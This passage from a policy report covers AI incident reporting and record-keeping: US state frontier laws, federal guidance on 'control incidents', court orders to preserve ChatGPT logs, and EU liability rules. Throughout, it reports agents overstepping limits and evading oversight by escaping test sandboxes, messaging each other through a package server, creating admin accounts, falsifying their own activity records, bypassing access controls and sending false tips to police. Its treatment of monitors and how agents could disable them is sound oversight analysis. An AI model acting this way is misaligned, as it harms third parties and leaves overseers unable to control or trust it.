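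California and Illinois allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing provisions don't mention the summaries of risks from internal use. New York expressly allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena find limits like those in California and Illinois confusing, because the summaries may contain the earliest evidence of danger to national security.

### Who checks the companies' claims

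*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports the laws' basic approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Under this approach, a company chooses its own methods but is legally bound by the commitments it publishes.

The Carnegie Endowment's report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also favours letting companies design their own safeguards, provided government bodies can verify what the companies say. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says California must build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives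 reports under SB 53, so they have practical knowledge of the law and, in some cases, a stake in it.

Verification is the weak part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the Act largely supports this. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send but gives it no specific power to inspect their test results or logs. The Act does protect staff who manage the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

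AEI's case for transparency is a persuasive reason to prefer flexible rules, but officials would still struggle to prove that a company's published summary was false if the company had deleted the results behind it. The public also can't yet judge how well incident reporting works, because the reports are confidential and California's first annual summary of them, which will omit the companies' names, isn't due until 2027.

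Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Advocates had also sought audits in California and New York, but neither final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

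The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, published the required reports and given senior staff real responsibility for safety, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

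Without records, an auditor can't confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, so the audits should encourage better record-keeping. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the Act doesn't require the developer to keep them. If a developer deletes its March test results before a December audit, the auditor can report that the evidence is missing, but the deletion itself may not break the law.

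State officials have less access than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove any material it examines, so an AI auditor in Illinois could be left with no audit papers. Accountants who audit US public companies must keep theirs for seven years.

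## Voluntary federal guidance and pre-release access in the United States

Congress has not passed a law like those in California, New York and Illinois. Federal officials have instead published voluntary guidance, which covers many more incidents than the state laws do, and asked developers for early access to their models. In June 2026 they also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

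### The ten practices

Three agencies wrote the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), and published it on 16 October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones.

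The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term for AI. Elsewhere, the term usually means a system far more capable than any human. The agencies' "SI agent" is any system that can take in information and act by itself towards a goal, typically a generative model with tools, so in practice it means an AI agent.

The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale says they apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which were involved in most of the known incidents of 2026.

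| Stage | Practices | A relevant moment in the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organization | Agents used a package server as a message board |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | A scan triggered an alert on 27 June |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down | Staff let the test continue after that alert |
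| Recover | 7. Strengthen containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July |

### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies call an event a control incident if an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. OpenAI had a control incident under this definition no later than 27 June, when its staff found agents exchanging messages through the package server and reaching other machines. Even the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later may not have been reportable under the state laws.

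The limits can be explicit or implicit. Anthropic had not told its model to avoid submitting forms, so the model broke no written rule when it sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. It did break an implicit limit, because a model that is inventing practice tasks obviously shouldn't send made-up material to the police. The agencies give unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. However, engineers may disagree about which limits were implicit or which actions were significant. The agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas that need more work.

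The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Most people use "near miss" for an event that almost caused harm, which would include an agent escaping its sandbox without doing damage. The agencies would class that escape as a full incident. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, which is probably a near miss in the agencies' sense. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a collection of near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

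The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed. They treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, or if the action resulted from a hidden trigger that someone deliberately trained into the model. The event may still be a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. This separation makes sense because the remedies differ, but a company can't apply it without good records.

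Suppose the stranger's account number in the invented rent case came from a forged email. The fraudster arguably directed the payment, so it wasn't a control incident. If the model made up the number, the payment was an unauthorized financial transaction, which is another of the agencies' examples of a control incident. An app company that had saved the agent's outputs but not the email could not tell which had happened. Investigators would also need training records to rule out a hidden trigger.

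The agencies have not described control incidents consistently. The definition in the guidance does not require real-world impacts, but the NSA (2026) wrote in a press release on 20 October that control incidents involve significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might not count the message board that OpenAI's staff found in June, since it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

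### Evidence and monitors

The fifth practice is for companies to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer, under the guidance companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report.

Companies have to set up record collection before anything goes wrong. Under the first practice, they should restrict agents' network access, if possible to a list of approved destinations, and route any access through a monitored gateway. The gateway records traffic independently of the agent, so investigators can check its record against the agent's activity log.

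Retention is harder to reconcile with the agencies' recommendation that companies use single-use infrastructure where possible, which means setting up a fresh environment for a task and not reusing it. This would make it harder for agents to leave notes for one another. But investigators could read the notes from May only because the package server still existed in July and OpenAI preserved its storage. A company that discards an environment after each run must first copy out the logs and any files the agent created, or it will routinely destroy evidence of incidents it hasn't discovered yet.

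The sixth practice, shutting down undesired activity, can also destroy evidence, as OpenAI risked when it re-imaged compromised machines. The agencies list evidence before shutdown, but they also want companies to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so the order isn't strict. If agents are attacking a hospital, stopping them is more important than finishing a copy of a disk. Disconnecting a machine without erasing it can often stop the agents and preserve the evidence.

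Investigators may need records from long before the incident to analyse it. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack partly to training tasks that had rewarded cheating. A company that interpreted "evidence" as only the logs from the week of an attack could reconstruct every action and still miss that cause.

The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. They need securing because an agent with enough access could switch one off or alter its data. In July, agents created administrator accounts and falsified some records of their own actions. Staff can validate a monitor by testing whether it detects what it should, for example by staging a harmless escape attempt and seeing whether the alert arrives and who reads it.

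The monitor is often an AI system. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on such systems. The agencies do ask for both people and AI to test the control measures before use. No human team could read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, so companies need AI monitors, but people can check samples of what the monitors classify as harmless.

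The agencies also recommend independent external auditors. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established cybersecurity firms. A security firm may well be better at tracing an intrusion, while METR and Redwood know more about why a model misbehaves. But neither is fully independent if the company decides which weeks and questions the review covers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

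Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives to be informed of the risks and then personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Such involvement might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when OpenAI's test continued on the advice of on-call staff.

More detailed federal advice on evidence is still to come. On 2 November, NIST published a report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among areas for future work.

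Federal agencies must already meet logging requirements on their own systems, although the October guidance leaves record-keeping voluntary for AI developers. A White House memorandum from May, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), measures how well agencies collect and retain logs. After a known or suspected compromise of a federal network, agencies must give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows.

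### Notifying the government

Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for companies to share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near misses. All ten practices in the guidance are voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

The White House had used stronger language a week earlier. After Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had submitted visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

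Despite the word "must", this statement does not create a legal duty. The White House cannot impose a general reporting requirement on private companies without authority from Congress, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI incidents. Existing duties, such as those to report certain data breaches, apply regardless of the statement. A developer that did not report an incident outside those duties would risk displeasing the administration but would face no penalty for disobeying the task force.

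The statement also leaves unclear what "immediately" is measured from. If it means immediately after discovery, following the statement would have cut only nine of the 81 days between the false police tip and Anthropic's notice to the police.

The task force first met formally in mid-October. According to Hoefer, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer expects the task force to cover a wider range of events than the October guidance does, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. In early November, he said the government was still building its incident-reporting process. For now, developers can use the agencies' voluntary channels.

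Hoefer also points out that companies have a reason to hold back, because a candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation regulators reduce this fear by waiving some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The three agencies can't offer developers comparable protection through guidance alone, because guidance doesn't bind courts or state attorneys general.

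The Justice Department may give companies a reason to follow such practices anyway. On 3 December it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use SI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. These overlap considerably with the October practices. A company that had followed those practices could benefit if it came under criminal investigation, though most AI incidents will never lead to one.

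### Early access and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could access the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

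Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government says participation is voluntary, and the wording of the order supports this, since a developer does not need a permit to release a model. The disagreement is about what happens to a developer that refuses. After the June withdrawal, a company planning an expensive launch would have to consider that officials might use export controls against it too, and might hand over its model early to avoid that risk. One forced withdrawal can't establish that every refusal would lead to another, but it leaves developers with much less assurance that they can refuse without consequences.

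Even if the arrangement works like licensing, it lacks the features that make a licence useful as safety evidence. Under the published rules for medical devices, a manufacturer knows broadly what it must submit, and the FDA must decide on that basis. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), published by The Information in November, reported that officials were withholding details of the AI framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests a model has to pass, or whether anyone keeps the results for a later investigation. The administration may have good reasons to keep some cybersecurity tests secret, but those reasons hardly apply to how long a test report must be kept.

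Early access could still prevent harm. Government testers may know about threats that the company doesn't, and they can find a dangerous ability while the company can still delay the release. But 30 days before release is late for a model that the company has been running internally for months. A pre-release check would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

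### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. The bill would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. The department would also decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds, in consultation with developers and other experts.

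If those thresholds had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 19 August, a week after its security team documented it and 22 days before it told Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the Australians would have depended on someone there to pass it on. The duty to report dangerous capabilities could also produce some safety evidence before release, since developers often discover these capabilities in testing, though a report that a model can write working attacks is much less useful to an investigator than the tests behind it.

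The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is broader. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with supporters from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer:

- model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model and its test results;
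- risk-management frameworks and continuing risk assessments;
- independent audits;
- reports of serious safety incidents.

This resembles the Illinois law on a national scale, and the audits would again depend on developers having kept their test results. A federal duty to keep them would fill the gap New York created when it repealed its record-keeping clause.

The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a draft on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A single standard would spare developers from comparing three definitions and deadlines during an emergency. But a three-year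 override starting in 2027 could, depending on its wording, suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The effect on the evidence would depend on whether the federal audits were at least as thorough and started as soon.

A third proposal concerns investigation after an incident. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November that lawmakers from both parties had proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for the government's own AI agents. The board could be modeled on crash investigators, but much would depend on its power to demand records. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, could not compel companies to provide evidence, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Even a board with that power would need a separate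 rule requiring developers to keep records before an incident.

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

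## Court orders to preserve ChatGPT logs, and rules on missing evidence

Without a federal record-keeping law, Americans who need an AI company's logs usually have to go to court. In the biggest test so far, a copyright case, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. Other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced their articles for users. The best evidence of how often this happened is in ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations between users and the chatbot. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, and the court did not order it to stop until more than 16 months after the Times sued.

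### The order of May 2025

The publishers first asked for such an order in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence disputes, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked why OpenAI couldn't separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no answer. On 13 May, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

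OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. This is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others. At the January hearing, Wang had imagined a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the conversations. On 16 May she refused to reconsider the order, noting that OpenAI had not addressed this possibility. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they were infringing copyright. The same reasoning applies to safety, because someone who plans a fraud with a chatbot has more reason than most users to delete the conversation.

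The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and business customers with zero data retention as exempt. The order stopped OpenAI from deleting records but did not require it to create any. OpenAI never stored the zero-retention customers' conversations, so it had none to preserve. If the tenant's budgeting app had used zero retention, a similar order would have preserved nothing at the model developer, even if a judge had issued it before the rent went missing.

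OpenAI's main objection was privacy. In a letter to Wang on 14 May, OpenAI (2025) said the order would force it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In its appeal to Stein, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and complained that it ignored the privacy decisions of users, almost none of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit.

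The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new conversations as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep what it had saved over those four and a half months, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep saving conversations from accounts linked to 89 web domains that the publishers named. European data protection law is the likely reason for the exception, though the order doesn't state one.

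### Twenty million conversations

The parties next disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample.

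On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details, combined with the court's existing limits on access, would not protect users. She also noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million conversations. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those in an earlier wiretap case because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

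OpenAI had meanwhile delivered the sample on 15 December with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence and more than eight months after the preservation order. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, so they could show behaviour that later logs would not.

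OpenAI says the sample supports its case. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the company says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

The publishers (the "News Plaintiffs") want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. In a motion of 9 July 2026, they allege that OpenAI continued to delete conversations after the preservation order, including more than a million chosen for the sample. OpenAI replaced these, and another 731,402 that it said were affected by a processing error, with other conversations. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite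 history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

No ruling on this motion has been reported, but Wang said at a February hearing that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting in November for a decision on the main copyright questions. OpenAI has told the court that it cannot restore the deleted conversations, so nobody can check how many copied articles they contained, if any.

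Even the logs that survived were hard to use. The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations in a way that made them unsearchable, and had no document explaining every field in its logs. If a law required companies to keep their logs but not to keep them searchable and understandable, investigators could face the same problems.

### What US courts can do about lost records

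US law generally lets a company delete records until it knows, or should know, that they may be relevant to a lawsuit. From then on it must suspend routine deletion of those records. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a court can do if electronic records are lost. It applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The company should have preserved the records because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable.
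2. It lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps.
3. Nobody can restore or replace them.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the company from using related evidence. The harshest penalties require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the records. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury to do the same, or decide the case against it.

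Until 2015, some federal courts, including those in New York, also allowed that presumption when a company was only negligent. The committee that revised the rule wanted to end this because companies were hoarding data for fear of losing a case over a careless deletion. That concern was sensible for old office email, but under the revised rule a careless company can destroy the decisive log and still avoid the presumption.

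Rule 37(e) would not help the tenant whose rent went to a stranger, because the model developer deleted its log weeks before she complained. Unless the developer already had reason to expect a lawsuit, it had no duty to preserve the log, so a court could not penalize it under the rule. The rule works best when the injured person learns of the harm immediately and can identify the company responsible.

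How much a company must preserve may also be unclear until a judge decides. The publishers say that OpenAI should have been saving ChatGPT conversations since December 2023. OpenAI can answer that in January 2025 Judge Wang refused to order it to preserve them wholesale. A rule setting a fixed retention period would have settled the question in advance.

### The European presumption

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) gives companies a stronger reason to produce their records. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, an injured person who shows that a claim is plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant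 does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

Suppose a patient in 2028 uses an app whose AI agent reads prescriptions and sets reminders. She is prescribed 5 mg of a blood thinner a day, but the app reminds her to take 10 mg, and after nine days she is in hospital with internal bleeding. She has the prescription and a screenshot of the reminder. The company says she must have changed the dose herself. The company's activity log would show whether she or the agent entered the wrong dose.

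Without the presumption, she has to prove that the app was defective. The screenshot shows what the app told her but not who set the dose. If the company withholds the log and the court can do nothing about it, she loses because the two explanations remain equally possible.

With the presumption, her documents probably make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the log shows that she typed 10 mg, she will probably lose, as she should. If the company refuses to produce the log, the court presumes a defect. She must still show that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes this too if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. Bleeding is a typical result of an overdose of blood thinner, so the court would presume causation here.

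The outcome is less certain if the log no longer exists:

| What happened to the log | US federal court | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but defies an order to produce it | The judge can treat the disputed fact as proved | The court presumes a defect |
| The company deleted it after her complaint to weaken her case | The judge can presume it was unfavourable | Probably a presumption, but the directive does not say so |
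| The company carelessly deleted it after her complaint | Only measures that cure the harm to her case | Unsettled, but the directive does not require proof of intent |
| The company deleted it after 30 days, before her complaint | No penalty under Rule 37(e) | Unsettled, because the company can say it had nothing to disclose |

In the last situation, the patient may have another option, because a court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and she shows that a defect is likely. Judges have yet to decide how this applies to deleted AI logs. If they excuse routine deletion, the directive could encourage companies to delete early, because courts can order a company to produce logs it has kept, while a company with no logs may escape the presumption.

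A standing duty to log would reduce this risk. Under the directive, courts also presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble says this includes products without legally required logging functions. But a maker can include those functions and still delete the logs too soon. A person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, far longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs under the AI Act.

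The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. So the tenant could not use it to recover her rent, and the job applicant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th could not use it either.

### The privacy case against long retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit, so each company must justify how long it keeps the data. A European law requiring retention could justify keeping data longer, but a US court order alone does not.

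Even a retention law might not survive in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The judges objected, among other things, that it covered people with no connection to serious crime. The directive covered who contacted whom but not what they said, so a law that made AI companies keep everyone's conversations would intrude much further. Supporters of such a law could reply that the directive served police investigations, whereas accident investigators would need only a few of the records, but companies would still have to store all of them.

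Once a company stores records, other people will want them. In the Times case, OpenAI had to give its opponents' experts and lawyers the 20 million conversations, without identifying details, even though they came from people who weren't parties to the lawsuit. Police, immigration officials and divorce lawyers could ask for other conversations with the names included. Thieves would also want the records, especially agents' logs, which may contain passwords and account numbers. Regulators removed most investors' personal details from the Consolidated Audit Trail because of similar fears.

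Some businesses choose a supplier because it promises not to keep their data. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the preservation order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, because paying customers might switch to providers whose promises a court had not overridden. A law that applied to every provider would remove most of that disadvantage, but it would not satisfy a hospital that objects to any outside company storing its patients' data. The hospital could keep the required log itself, but then the party most likely to be blamed for a mistake might hold the only copy.

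### Partial remedies

Redaction can protect the people in a log while keeping the rest of the record, and it need not be expensive. In August 2025 an OpenAI witness estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, plus computing costs. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had already done this for 78 million conversations by June 2023.

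Deciding what to remove is harder. In the rent case, the stranger's account number is sensitive personal data but also the most important evidence. If software blacked it out, investigators could not tell whether the email and the payment used the same number. Replacing each account number with a consistent code, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does with customers, would let them compare the two.

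While the preservation order was in force, OpenAI kept the saved conversations in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. This protects users from curious employees, but the company still holds evidence that may be used against it. An outside custodian could instead hold an encrypted copy while the company held the key. This would prevent the company from quietly deleting the copy and the custodian from reading it. A court could still order both to cooperate, so the arrangement would offer little protection against a government that misused its powers.

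A company can also delete most sessions quickly and keep only those its safety systems flag, as Anthropic does with its most capable models. This greatly reduces the personal data it stores, but it preserves evidence only of the failures someone thought to look for.

A random sample would include some unflagged failures and could show how common a fault is, but it would be much less useful for tracing a particular accident. A company that kept 20 million of 20 billion conversations at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of keeping the one it needed.

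The agreement that ended the preservation order requires OpenAI to keep saving conversations from named accounts, which suggests another approach. A law could let any user have the records of a session preserved by reporting a problem, without filing a lawsuit. The patient with the wrong dose could do this within the usual 30 days, but the tenant, who noticed nothing for two months, would still be too late.

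## Deciding what to record before the failure is known

A court can order a company to preserve records only if the company already makes them, so someone has to decide what to record before anyone knows how the system will fail. That choice differs from one set of rules to the next.

| Rules | What triggers the duty | What the company records | For how long | Who can read it | How others can detect changes | What it must show before release | Before or after major harm |
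|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Flying a covered aircraft | Listed measurements and cockpit sound | A loop, with 2 or 25 hours of sound | Investigators, within limits; the airline | Physical protection only | Certification of the aircraft type | Mostly after crashes |
| US securities firms | Acting as a broker; handling an order | Ledgers, messages and every step of an order | Mostly 3 to 6 years | Regulators | Unerasable storage, or a log of every edit | Nothing under these rules | Firms' own records before the 2010 crash, the shared trail after it |
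| US medical devices | Designing a device, mainly in class II or III | Requirements, tests and design changes; injury reports | The device's expected life, at least 2 years | FDA inspectors; the public sees many injury reports | Documented revisions | Similarity to an older device, or scientific evidence | Mostly after injuries |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Selling a system for a listed use | Technical file; log of relevant events | File 10 years, logs at least 6 months | The company; authorities on request | No set method | A conformity check, usually its own | Before, but postponed to December 2027 or later |
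| State frontier laws | Training above 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Full text of any document it redacts | 5 years | The company; in Illinois, its auditor | No set method | A published summary of its risk assessments | Before any catastrophe |
| US federal guidance | The company's decision to follow it | Evidence of what agents did | No binding period | The company, and agencies it chooses to tell | Tamper-resistant logs | Nothing binding | After the Hugging Face attack |
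| US court orders | A lawsuit, begun or foreseeable | Relevant records it already has | Until the court ends the duty | The other side's lawyers and experts | Penalties for loss | Nothing | After |

Regulators learned from disasters to require many of the specific items in this table. The FAA required existing airliners to record rudder positions only after two 737s had crashed. Legislators wrote the European and state AI laws without comparable experience, and those laws name few or none of the events that companies must log.

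### Working back from possible causes

Ezell and colleagues start from the kinds of cause an incident can have, so they don't need to predict the incident itself. They adapted the idea from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a pilot's mistake back through supervision to the airline's organization. For AI agents they propose three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
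- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job: an unclear task, a faulty tool, or false or malicious information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The term describes visible flaws in the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

One incident can have all three. In the invented case of the misdirected rent, each would require different evidence and a different repair.

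| Kind of cause | What may have gone wrong | Records that would test it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The February update trained the model to interrupt people less | Change logs, training records, logs from the scaffolding | Retrain the model |
| Contextual | A forged email supplied the account number | The user's instructions, the email as the agent received it, details of the payment tool | Check changed bank details with the landlord |
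| Cognitive | The agent noticed the new number but did not treat it as a warning | Chain of thought, outputs and actions | Add this situation to the tests |

Ezell and colleagues find that three parts of an activity log help identify every kind of cause: the chain of thought, the model's responses and actions, and details such as times and identifiers. A company that can store very little should probably start with those. But it would lose the forged email unless the agent quoted it in its reasoning.

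They also want companies to record how an agent gained access to a tool and what state the tool was in before, during and after use. Otherwise, a shopping agent's log might show that it pressed "buy" but not what was in the basket.

A framework built from known causes can still omit an important part of the system. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and concluded that evaluators should also log the grader (the program or model that marks an agent's work), including its input, marking rules and decision. Two of OpenAI's cases support this. In one, described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the responses correct, and such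 marks can teach a model to repeat what it did. In the other case, on 6 October, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

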